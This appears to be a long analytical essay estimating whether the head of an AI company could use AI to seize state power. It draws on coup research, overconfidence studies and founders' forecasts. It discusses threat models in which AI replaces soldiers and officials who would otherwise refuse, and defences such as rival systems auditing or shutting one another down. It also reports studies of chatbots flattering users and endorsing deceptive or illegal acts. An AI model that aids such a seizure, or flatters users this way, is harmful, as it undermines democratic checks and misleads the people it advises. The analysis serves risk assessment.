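Forethought notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow unlawful orders has been a crucial check on power. Chin and Wright find that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect. If AI systems could do the work of all these people and would not defect, they would remove the most common cause of failure, and the historical success rate would be too low an estimate of the odds.

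Suppose that half of all attempts fail, and that four in five of those failures happen because people refuse to take part or change sides. If AI could prevent those failures, the success rate would rise from 50% to 90%. Nobody knows the true proportion, and AI would cause failures of its own, but the example shows why one cannot simply apply the past success rate to an attempt that uses AI. AI might also help a new ruler stay in power. In Ghana, the officers needed the cooperation of a society that had turned against them, and Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might replace that cooperation.

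All this depends on AI being as advanced as Forethought assumes. Much of the argument also depends on governments and armies having already given AI work that people now do. While soldiers and officials are still mostly human, the check Forethought describes remains in place.

Davidson gave AXRP several reasons to doubt that a company could exploit such a change. An army would probably use hundreds of specialized AI systems rather than one general model, so a company's influence over its own model might not extend to the equipment that matters. Contractors and military reviewers would check the designs, and they already worry about foreign spies inside AI companies. If two companies trained their systems separately, each system could also audit the other, and a government could require that one be able to shut the other down. A leader who controlled one company would then need the other company's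 system to fail too.

Governments would also adapt. Past coups show how states respond to soldiers, whom they have learned to watch, and a company might at first attract less suspicion. But if AI made a takeover by a company look more plausible, legislators, generals and foreign governments would have more reason to guard against one. A leader who expects AI to improve but assumes that defences will stay the same will overestimate his chances.

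In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a new model that could find and exploit software weaknesses on its own. Such a model lets a smaller group cause serious disruption, which supports Forethought's view that history understates the odds. But Anthropic also gave early access, through Project Glasswing, to companies that run important software and infrastructure, so that they could repair weaknesses first. If defenders get a head start, an attacker's advantage may be brief.

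That arrangement assumes the company can be trusted, because a private firm decides who gets to prepare and when. It would protect much less against one of the firm's own leaders. Rival developers with comparable models could equip defenders without that leader's permission, and several had strong hacking models before the end of the year. Disrupting a country's computers is also very different from governing it. Better hacking is evidence about one part of an attempt, but it is weak evidence about whether millions of people would go on to obey.

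### Whether confidence can make itself true

A leader's confidence might influence the people he needs, and so change the chance of success he is trying to estimate. Singh, in *Seizing Power*, studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He favours treating a coup as a *coordination game*, in which everyone tries to do what they expect everyone else to do, over treating it as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the side with more support in the army wins.

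Suppose each shop in a town can accept only one of two payment apps. Every shop wants the app that most other shops will choose, because customers will have that one. If the shops all expect each other to pick the first app, they will, even if most would have preferred the second. Either app can win, and a convincing rumour that one has already won might be enough to make it win.

In Singh's account, soldiers are in a similar position, with far more to lose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people in a coup can hardly tell whether it will succeed, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Most want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side. So a government that many soldiers dislike can survive if each expects the others to defend it, and a small faction can win if the rest come to believe that it already has. War on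 the Rocks's review of the book calls such a belief potentially self-fulfilling.

A leader could therefore argue for trusting a high estimate because his belief in success will spread to others, and their belief will bring it about. Singh found a strong correlation between success and the ability to project control, but plotters who seem to be in control often are. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, and a general's confidence may partly come from his better position.

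A leader's confidence may improve his chance of success and still be too high. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance if the leader has no confidence, and each ten points of confidence add one point to the chance. A leader who is 90% confident then has a 19% chance. His confidence has nearly doubled his chance, but he still overestimates it by 71 points. Only a confidence of about 11% would match the chance it produces. For 90% to be accurate, confidence alone would have to raise the chance from 10% to 90%.

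The outcome of a coordination game depends on other people's beliefs, not the leader's own, and a leader can look confident while privately holding a sober estimate of the odds. Sincere belief may be more persuasive, as it perhaps is for founders trying to win over investors. But a leader's opponents can project confidence too, and a company head who had to work in secret could not begin to persuade the public until late in the attempt.

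AI would weaken the effect further. A soldier may join whichever side he expects to win, but an AI system that replaced him would act according to its training and instructions, and the leader's confidence would not fix any hidden flaw in it. The more human followers AI replaced, the less the leader's confidence could help bring about the outcome he expected.

Some people would still have to choose a side, including officials, rival companies and foreign governments. Davidson suggests that a minority of loyal AI systems might be enough if all the others were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. The outcome would then depend heavily on how other people had set up those systems, which the leader's confidence on the day could not change.

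### A range

On AXRP, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the figure "very made up". It covers presidents as well as companies and includes the chance that nobody tries, so it is not the chance that a leader who tried would succeed. He reached it by supposing that two of the necessary steps each had about a 40% chance. The first was roughly that someone would go that far without being stopped, and the second was that the plan would then work. Only the second is relevant to a leader's odds, and it should be lower for a company, because Davidson thinks the technical hurdle is much higher for a company than for a president.

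A more explicit estimate separates two situations. In the first, the head of a company has neither troops nor public office and still needs people who might refuse to help. His chance of lasting control over an established democracy would be very small, perhaps 0.5% to 2%. In the second, AI can replace those people, and his chance might be 20% to 50%. The 50% figure is the success rate of ordinary coups, whose leaders begin with troops but need to hold power for only a week to count as successful. The 20% figure allows for rival developers, new defences and the difficulty of keeping control. For the probability that AI can replace those people by the time he acts, 2% and 40% are reasonable low and high values. All of these inputs are judgements, since none of the datasets supplies them.

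| Chance that AI can replace those who might refuse | Chance of success with the low values | Chance of success with the high values |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 3% |
| 40% | 8% | 21% |

The record therefore supports a probability between about 1% and about 20%. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about whether AI could make human cooperation unnecessary. Starting with every input at its low value, raising the chance that it could from 2% to 40% multiplies the result by about nine, while raising all the other inputs to their high values multiplies it by about three. A longer list of coups would barely narrow the range, since all past coups needed human cooperation.

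A leader might know better than outsiders what his company's systems can do, and could wait until they had passed demanding tests. If he were justifiably 80% sure that AI could replace the people who might refuse, his chance of success would be up to 40%. Even complete certainty on that point would support no more than 50% with these inputs, because his tests could not show how rivals and governments would respond. A leader who believes his chance is 60% would have to explain why he should do better than generals who already had an army.

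## How far the leaders of AI companies fit the pattern

Only five or six people run the leading AI companies, and most of the evidence on overconfidence comes from shop owners, students, finance executives and engineers. Lee and colleagues' comparison of founders with hired chief executives is a little more relevant, but an average over hundreds of firms is weak evidence about so few individuals. It would be stronger evidence if overconfidence were a stable trait that people carry from one kind of judgement to another.

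### Whether overconfidence carries over from one task to another

In the summer of 2023, 381 American baseball fans took three ten-question tests, in which they predicted the winners of baseball games, solved visual puzzles and guessed the weights of people in photographs. After each test they estimated their own score, the average score and how widely the scores were spread.

On the weight test, the fans thought they had got 5.4 answers right on average, but they had got 1.9. On the puzzles, the same people slightly underestimated themselves, guessing 4.2 when they had got 4.4. The people who overestimated themselves most on one test were mostly not the ones who did so on another. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that a person's error in one case perfectly predicts their error in the other, and 0 means that it doesn't predict it at all.

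| Form of overconfidence | Different tasks, 381 fans | Different tasks ten months later, 138 of the same fans | Same task a week apart, 135 football fans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

For comparison, people's scores for extraversion a week apart correlate at about 0.92.

Overprecision looks much more stable than the other two forms of overconfidence, and Moore and Healy had also found it the most persistent. But the way the researchers measured it may explain part of this. They compared the spread of scores that each fan guessed with the true spread, which is the same for everyone. The correlation therefore shows only that people who guessed a narrow spread on one test tended to do so on the next. On average, the guesses were too wide. When 242 other people expressed their certainty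 about a single estimate in four ways, including a bet and a 90% range, the four measures correlated with one another at only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.46 for simulated people with consistent beliefs and similar noise.

The low figures for overestimation have the opposite weakness, because they may hide a real tendency to expect too much. The fans did no better than chance at predicting baseball games, so their scores were mostly luck, and subtracting those scores from the ones they expected can obscure the tendency. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, an adversarial collaboration (a study that researchers who disagree design together), dealt with this by using tasks on which performance was meant to be random. Among 942 US adults, those who were confident on one such task tended to be confident on the others, and the two teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". *Individual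 differences in overconfidence* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2026) reports a "core overconfidence" that all three forms share and that is stable over time, even though any two measures of it correlate only modestly.

Both camps could be right. How a student answers one exam question is a poor guide to how they will answer another, but total exam scores are fairly consistent. Similarly, if overestimation on any two tasks correlated at 0.12, a person's average over twenty tasks would correlate at 0.73 with their average over twenty others, which looks very much like a trait. But the average over twenty tasks would correlate at only 0.30 with their overestimation on one new task.

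A seizure attempt would be a single new task, so even a long record of a leader's other forecasts, good or bad, would be a weak guide to his error in forecasting it. The small-business owners who repeated their errors for two years were forecasting the same thing every quarter, so their record doesn't show that errors carry over to a new task.

### Founders who gave themselves poor odds

Most of the owners whom Cooper and colleagues surveyed thought they would probably succeed, but some of the most famous founders say they thought they would probably fail. Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX and later the AI company xAI, said in 2012 that he would have been "insane" to think the odds were in his favor (CBS News, *SpaceX founder Elon Musk in 2012*). He has also put the early chances of SpaceX and the car maker Tesla at "maybe 10%" (Stanford eCorner, *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving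 Tesla*, 2015).

Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, interviewed Elon Musk for a startup podcast and asked how he had decided to start SpaceX (Altman, 2016, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*). Musk agreed that the decision would have been insane if he had wanted the best return for the risk. He said he aimed to improve rocket technology, because otherwise humanity would be stuck on Earth. He had accepted that he would probably lose everything, but thought that even a failed company might make some progress that another company could continue.

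Jeff Bezos told the first investors in Amazon that there was a 70% chance they would lose their money. He now thinks even that was too optimistic, Fortune (2025) reported. A founder can therefore quote poor odds and still overestimate the chance of success. If the evidence supported a 10% chance, a founder who claimed 30% would be overestimating threefold, the same proportional error as claiming 90% when the evidence supported 30%.

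In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Bezos recalled telling his boss at a New York investment firm about the plan. The boss said it was a good idea but would be a better one for somebody who didn't already have a good job. This reply is a mild version of the self-defeat argument, and it did not persuade Bezos. He imagined himself at 80, decided he would not regret having failed but might regret never having tried, and left in the middle of the year without his annual bonus.

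These accounts are weaker evidence than they look. The founders gave most of them after they had succeeded, when long odds make the achievement more impressive, and interviewers rarely ask the founders of bankrupt companies for theirs. Still, the odds may well have been poor, whatever the founders believed at the time. By late 2008, three SpaceX rockets had failed, and the company had money for one more launch.

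Emails written before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence. Fortune (2024) quotes one in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued for attaching it to Tesla. He thought this was the only route that could hope to compete with Google, and that even then the probability of becoming a counterweight was small. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity would almost definitely develop AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman was arguing about what was at stake, and he gave no odds of success.

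Founders who act because they overestimate their chances should behave differently from founders who act because the stakes seem enormous. Suppose two people put their savings into ventures that each have a 10% chance of success. One believes the chance is 60%. The other knows it is 10% but thinks success would be worth far more than ten times what he stands to lose. Good evidence about the odds should make the first withdraw but not the second. The second might withdraw if someone else were already doing the work, since his attempt would then matter less. He would also be more likely to expect failure and to warn investors. The recorded statements of Musk and Bezos fit the second person better, but they can't rule out a mixture of the two motives, such as a founder who is drawn by the stakes but says 10% when the evidence supports 1%.

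A leader who thought it vital that he, rather than a rival or a foreign government, control advanced AI might be willing to act even if he thought his odds were poor. Correcting his estimate of those odds would then do little to deter him. This is a problem for the self-defeat argument, which assumes that leaders who see poor odds will hold back.

But the founders' reasons don't transfer easily to an attempt to seize power. Musk expected that a failed rocket company could still leave something useful behind, and Bezos could have found another job in finance. A leader who failed to seize power couldn't count on either. Bezos also applied his regret test to a lawful choice. In the same interview, he said people mostly regret what they didn't do, but he made an exception for bad acts such as murder.

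### The leaders' forecasts about AI

In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who led its research, sent Musk a series of forecasts, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Several had dates, so they can be checked.

| Forecast, June or July 2017 | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2 | July 2017 | Beat the world's best players on 11 August 2017 |
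| Make a robot hand do one of three feats, such as solving a Rubik's cube | December 2017 | Solved the cube in October 2019 |
| Completely solve adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool an AI system) | August 2017 | No, nor for years afterwards |
| Robotics completely solved | July 2020 | No |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | No, but AI had done so by 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | No, but AI reached the top level around 2025 |
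| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right |

Sutskever got most of the dates wrong but correctly predicted much of what would happen. Many experts in 2017 would have thought it far-fetched that AI would prove famous theorems within a decade. He also argued that the right algorithms would follow once researchers had enough computing power, an idea that later guided much of the industry. An investor who had believed him would have invested early and probably become rich.

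These messages were private, but Sutskever was writing to a donor and argued in the July email for much more money, so he may have been promoting the company as well as forecasting. They are also only one person's forecasts over about a month.

Public forecasts by other leaders are mixed too. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out novel insights, and by late 2026 AI had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI could be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within twelve. That was too fast for the software industry as a whole but much closer to correct for companies like his own. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that AI agents at Anthropic now work six times as many hours as its human employees. Sceptics who expected AI to remain a minor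 aid to programmers were further from correct than Amodei.

Musk told Altman in September 2016 that a meaningful number of people could perhaps go to Mars in about ten years, "maybe nine". Ten years later, nobody had gone. He had hedged the forecast, but he also called the odds of a Mars colony "pretty good". He had earlier given SpaceX less than a one in ten chance of succeeding. The same person can therefore be pessimistic about one venture and optimistic about another, as the baseball fans were about their tests.

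He has also been too pessimistic. By OpenAI's account, he said in January 2018 that the organization was heading for certain failure unless it merged with Tesla. OpenAI never merged with Tesla, and released ChatGPT less than five years later. In December 2018, according to PC Gamer, he put the chance that OpenAI would be relevant beside Google at "0%", and added "Not 1%". He assumed no dramatic change in execution and resources, and OpenAI created a for-profit arm to raise money three months later. That makes the forecast harder to score, but by putting the chance at zero he left no room for surprises.

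Such a list isn't enough to measure these leaders' calibration, because most of the forecasts have no probability attached and people remember the striking ones. It does suggest that the leaders often see where the technology is going before others do, and expect it to arrive sooner than it does.

In a survey from October 2026, staff at Anthropic expected faster AI progress than the US public did. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,334 Anthropic staff with 10,980 US adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

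The survey can't show which group is right about 2030. Staff may know more, since they use AI heavily. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Staff may also have absorbed their employer's hopes. Either way, a leader who works among them could have very high expectations of AI without seeming unusual.

Sacher and colleagues found that the staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do today. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the staff differed from the public in how much they expected of the technology, and much less in how they thought it would affect society. The staff's expertise gives little reason to trust their judgement of how a society would respond to an attempt to seize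 power.

### Why foresight about technology is not enough

A forecast that AI will prove a famous theorem comes true if anyone's system proves it. Thousands of people are trying, and no opponent is working to prevent a proof. Researchers can also test smaller systems first and use the results to predict how larger ones will perform. A leader planning to seize power would have opponents and no trial run, so predicting AI progress better than the sceptics would improve only his estimate of the technical steps.

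Chess players' forecasts are closer to a political plotter's in one respect, because an opponent is trying to beat them. But chess players get far better feedback than any plotter, since every rated game updates a public number that predicts their results. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* covers 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for nearly 19 years on average. They put their ability an average of 89 points above their ratings. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player who really was that much better than their rating would score about 63% against opponents with the same rating, instead of 50%.

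That error is modest and would hardly make a hopeless attempt attractive, but it persisted despite years of exact feedback on a single, familiar skill.

### Two contests for control of OpenAI

Leaders of AI companies have fought each other for power by lawful means, and two of these contests are documented. In 2017 OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive. The Decoder reports that Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman objected that Musk could gain "unilateral absolute control" over a future AI with general human abilities. The others rejected his terms, and he left in February 2018. OpenAI wrote in an earlier post that he planned to build a competitor to Google himself and had told the others he would support them in finding their own path.

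OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so the evidence is one side's selection. Still, the emails show that Musk expected OpenAI to fail without him or Tesla, and it became one of the leading AI companies. In 2016 he had advised Sutskever that overestimating competitors is far better than underestimating them.

The second contest lasted five days. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the following days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned and brought him back. Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove Altman, also signed. By the following Wednesday, the company had agreed to reinstate Altman under a mostly new board.

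Sutskever later testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had not expected the employees to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. If so, a co-founder who worked with these employees every day misjudged how they would react to a step he had helped to take, and his knowledge of AI did not help him predict it. Much as in Singh's account of coups, the outcome depended on what hundreds of other people would do once they saw what their colleagues were doing, so the directors' formal authority did not decide it.

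One case can't show how often such people misjudge a contest. Sutskever's testimony came almost two years after the event, and he gave no probability of success to compare with the result. The directors may also have thought they had a duty to remove Altman whatever the odds. Microsoft's offer made it much easier for the staff to threaten to leave, and without it the directors might have won.

The winner was also a chief executive whose staff overwhelmingly supported him. In their letter, OpenAI's employees demanded the return of their lawful boss, and they had jobs waiting at Microsoft if the board refused. The letter is poor evidence that they would have helped him break the law or risked prison for him, but a leader in that position might conclude that they would support him in anything.

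## Whether advisers or AI systems would correct the estimate

The people around a leader may judge his chances better than he does, because the plan is not theirs. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested this with some of the students from their computer tutorial experiment. These students expected to take 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Another 123 students read about them and predicted that they would take 8.5 days.

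About half of the observers mentioned the other student's past record, compared with 2% of the students forecasting for themselves, and the observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. Even the observers who saw only the other student's thoughts and plans, with no record, expected 8.0 days.

But the observers were no more accurate. They missed by 2.7 days on average and the students by 1.8, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager drawing up a schedule would gain little by replacing optimistic estimates with pessimistic ones. A pessimistic adviser would still be useful to a leader considering an attempt to seize power, because wrongly deciding against the attempt would harm nobody else.

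### Advisers who share the plan

An inner circle that helps make a plan no longer sees it from outside. Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005), in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, asked people to forecast when they would finish group projects, both individually and after a group discussion. The individual forecasts were too optimistic, and the group forecasts were even more so. Discussion made people focus on what would help them succeed.

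In one of the studies Jarrett (2005) describes in *Is your time always running out?*, the researchers told participants how long other groups had taken to finish the same puzzle. Group discussion still made the forecasts more optimistic. The researchers suggested combining people's separate forecasts instead of holding a discussion.

Groups are not always too optimistic. In Messervey's (2002) thesis, *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, groups facing an unfamiliar puzzle expected it to take longer than it did, perhaps because they had no experience of it. When Messervey told other groups the earlier completion times and offered them money to finish quickly, they were too optimistic. She changed both things at once, so it is unclear which mattered. An attempt to seize power would also be unfamiliar, but its planners would badly want it to succeed, just as the groups offered money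 wanted to finish quickly.

Discussion also seems to help less when people share a bias. In experiments by Minson and colleagues (2011), pairs who had to agree on an estimate were generally more accurate than individuals. Long-term dance partners estimating their own performance scores were an exception, because both partners were too optimistic and neither could correct the other. Pairs improved more when each person asked about the reasons for the other's estimate than when each explained their own, and a leader who presents his plan to loyal colleagues is mostly explaining.

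### Bets on other people's goals

Even strangers with a reason to be accurate can be too hopeful about someone else's plan. On the website Manifold, people bet play money on yes-or-no questions, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 of these markets, in which 1,660 users asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday.

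For personal questions, the final market prices implied that 49.4% of the outcomes would happen, and 45.0% did, a gap of 4.4 points. For markets about outside events, such as elections, the gap was 0.9 points. For personal questions that were still fairly uncertain at the end, with a final price between 20% and 80%, the gap was 9.4 points.

Nearly all the markets opened at a default of 50%, and the excess appeared within a day as other people traded, even where the user never bet, so users did not create it by talking up their own chances. Observers lowered the prices for outside events by 4.5 points that day, towards the rate at which such events happen, but lowered the prices for people's goals by only 0.8 points. When the question named a misfortune, such as falling ill, they lowered the price by 6.4 points.

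The observers may have been siding with the user, or they may have had little to go on except a stated goal, and Chen and colleagues can't tell which. Students who forecast from someone else's plan were still pessimistic, which counts slightly against the second explanation, although they also knew the deadline.

Much of the correction came from the users. Their bets supplied 38% of the movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for people who opened markets on outside events. Nearly half of the users' contribution came on the last day. Traders who had dealt with a user before did no better than those who had not.

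A company director who hears only the plan is in much the same position as these traders. To correct the forecast, the director would need to know how the work was going, and would have to learn that from the person who made the plan. Even the leader of an attempt to seize power would not know how other people would respond, and he might find out only after committing himself.

The effect is small, though. When Chen and colleagues compared markets of similar size, length and price, the difference between personal and outside questions shrank from 3.5 points to 2.2. An error of that size would rarely push a leader's estimate above the level at which he would act. The study is better evidence that outsiders can fail to remove a planner's optimism than that they add much to it.

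### What secrecy does

The head of a company could not ask his board about a plan to seize power, because the directors could remove him or call the police. Secrecy would also rule out lawyers, outside experts and betting markets. He could consult only people he trusted not to report him, and he would be most likely to trust those who already admired his judgement. Their agreement would reflect how he had chosen them more than his chances of success. If one of them had doubts, the others might never hear about them because, as Galinsky and Kray note, groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows.

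Each person a founder asked to help would have a strong reason to judge the odds independently. They would risk prison too, but would not be in charge if the attempt worked, so they would probably want better odds than the founder would.

Advisers or AI systems could be a powerful check on a leader's estimate. In the earlier example of the five leaders, each had a 14% chance of going ahead on an inflated estimate. If such a leader needs two other people to agree, and they use the same threshold but make errors independent of his, all three will favour going ahead only about once in 400 times. If the three share a bias that doubles the odds they see, this rises to about 4% of the time. If the other two adopt the leader's estimate, it returns to 14%.

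The check therefore depends on those people thinking for themselves, and on the leader being unable to replace them with AI systems.

### Advice from chatbots

A leader who can't safely consult people could consult an AI system, but chatbots tend to agree with users and flatter them, which is known as *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts.

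Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots about politics. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people more certain of their views and more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence. Chatbots that disagreed made people less certain, but participants considered them highly biased and the flattering ones unbiased.

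A chatbot can also mislead people through the evidence it selects. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a narrower rule that is tempting to guess, such as numbers that go up by two, also fits. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess and how sure they were of it, then saw another sequence.

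| How the chatbot chose new sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | Down 56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | Down 20.6 |
| No instructions (an ordinary chatbot) | 5.9% | Up 5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | Up 9.5 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot ended up slightly more confident than they began, although 94% of them were wrong. The task was abstract and had no stakes, but the same thing could happen with a real plan. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her town wants a second café, and she asks a chatbot for signs that it does. It gives her three, each of which she would be twice as likely to come across by chance if the town did want one. She calculates odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. But the chatbot could have found three such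 signs whether or not the town wanted a second café, so her estimate should still be 50%.

The broadest experiment is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or forecast a company's earnings. Participants said which way they leaned, and then some discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the conversation.

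When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more flattering, this benefit almost disappeared, but people did not become more extreme than those who had no conversation. The ordinary chatbot made people more confident in their final choices. It also made them 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a right answer, so some of the added confidence was justified.

Two other studies also found little effect of flattery on confidence. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. A flattering chatbot did not make users significantly more certain than a neutral one did, or lead them to rate themselves higher against the average person. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), confidence rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, with no significant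 difference between flattering and objective chatbots.

The least encouraging result comes from people whose jobs are closer to a leader's. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, and then to consult either ChatGPT or one another. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate. Talking to peers may have helped because, unlike the groups planning projects, these participants were not forecasting their own work. Dataconomy reports that the ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts down to the decimal point, a sign of overprecision.

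The accuracy result is weak because everyone was forecasting the price of the same share over the same month. If the price had jumped, the ChatGPT users might have been more accurate. The increases in optimism and precision do not depend on what the price did.

Conlon and Schwardmann's study deserves the most weight because it covers many kinds of decision and compares using a chatbot with not using one. It suggests that an ordinary chatbot would probably moderate a leader's view a little. The leaders of AI companies also know about sycophancy and may allow for it, since frequent AI users in that experiment moved further from their initial leanings. But nobody in these studies had spent months on a secret plan or could retrain the chatbot if it kept objecting. A flattering chatbot may also discourage people from asking anyone else. Ibrahim and colleagues found in another experiment that people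 who had discussed a problem with one felt more strongly that they had already talked it through.

### AI systems as forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). No AI had won it before. In Metaculus's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about AI models and people with exceptional forecasting records.

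There is good reason to expect some correction from AI systems, because planners tend to leave out how similar cases went, and an AI system could supply that information immediately. A leader who asked one a neutral question about the odds might well get an answer far below his own estimate.

AI forecasting systems have shown their skill on questions that resolve within months and often resemble earlier ones. A system that misjudges elections or quarterly sales can improve as the results come in, but there are no results to learn from for an attempt by the head of an AI company to take over a state. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also explains that even a perfect record means little if the questions were easy, so we can judge forecasters only against one another. A bot could therefore outperform every human and still be badly wrong about an unprecedented event.

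Forecasters in these tests are sometimes given a market price, which would not exist for a secret attempt to seize power. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it.

Habits that help AI systems win forecasting contests can also lead them to overestimate very unlikely events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results, found that the more successful winning bots tended to set a maximum and minimum for their forecasts. This protects a bot's score, since a confident mistake lowers it sharply. But a bot that never goes below 3% would give 3% for something with a 0.5% chance.

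The answer would also depend on how the leader framed the question. Conlon and Schwardmann sent pairs of messages to 102 other models. The messages in each pair described the same decision but stated opposite leanings. Every model gave more arguments, on average, for whichever side the message favoured. A leader could also ask in ten different ways and remember the most encouraging answer, which would repeat the error of choosing the best-looking of ten plans.

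Even if the founder worded the question neutrally, he would supply the most important fact himself. The estimate ranged from 1% to 20% mostly because it was uncertain whether AI could replace the people who might refuse to take part. If he told the system that his company's AI could already replace them, it might reasonably answer 50%, and the error would be in what he had told it.

### Premortems and reference classes

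Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend several remedies for people who think their project is unique, including *reference-class forecasting*, a formal use of the outside view, and the *premortem*, in which planners imagine that the project has already failed and explain why. Their statistical tests measure the effects of seeing a project as unique, not how well these remedies work.

The tutorial experiment comes close to testing both, since the students whose forecasts became unbiased had recalled their past record and then imagined it repeating. Buehler, Griffin and Ross point out that either step might explain the improvement, because no group imagined a late finish without first recalling the past.

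If the students had predicted from their past record alone, they would have replaced one bias with another. They said that they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, so those with a two-week deadline would have predicted 12.7 days, but they took 9.1 days. Their past assignments were apparently a poor match for this one, and a leader would have even more trouble finding a good match.

Chen and colleagues used older Manifold markets to calculate how much prices overstated people's chances of meeting their goals, then adjusted later prices to match. The standard measure of error fell by only 1.5%, which could be due to chance. Most of the error came from not knowing which people would succeed, and a general adjustment couldn't provide that information.

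These remedies appear to lower inflated forecasts without making forecasters much better at telling successes from failures. Lower forecasts would still be useful to a leader, who needs to know only whether his chance is above his threshold, but only if he wanted the answer. Kahneman's textbook team heard the relevant figures from its own expert and carried on, and the business owners who looked up their sales at researchers' request did not keep doing so. A leader who hopes to go ahead can choose successful start-ups as his reference class. He can also hold a premortem, write a solution beside every failure he imagines, and finish more confident than he began.

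## What inflated odds do to the expected value of an attempt

The runner's bet broke even at a chance of one in three because she stood to win $20 or lose $10. A leader's action threshold likewise depends on how much he values success (*V*), failure (*F*), and what he has if he makes no attempt (*S*). These values measure how much he cares about each outcome, not how much money it brings, so they already account for any dislike of risk.

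If he believes that his chance of success is *p*, the expected value of an attempt is *pV* + (1 − *p*)*F*. Attempting looks better than not attempting when

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

Subtracting *F* from both sides gives *p*(*V* − *F*) > *S* − *F*. As long as he prefers success to failure, we can divide by *V* − *F* to get the threshold, *s*:

*p* > *s* = (*S* − *F*) ÷ (*V* − *F*)

The numerator is what he loses by trying and failing, compared with not trying. The denominator is the difference in value between success and failure. For the runner, the fraction is 10 ÷ 30. Multiplying all three values by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves *s* unchanged. We can therefore set *F* to 0 and *V* to 1, which makes *s* equal to *S*.

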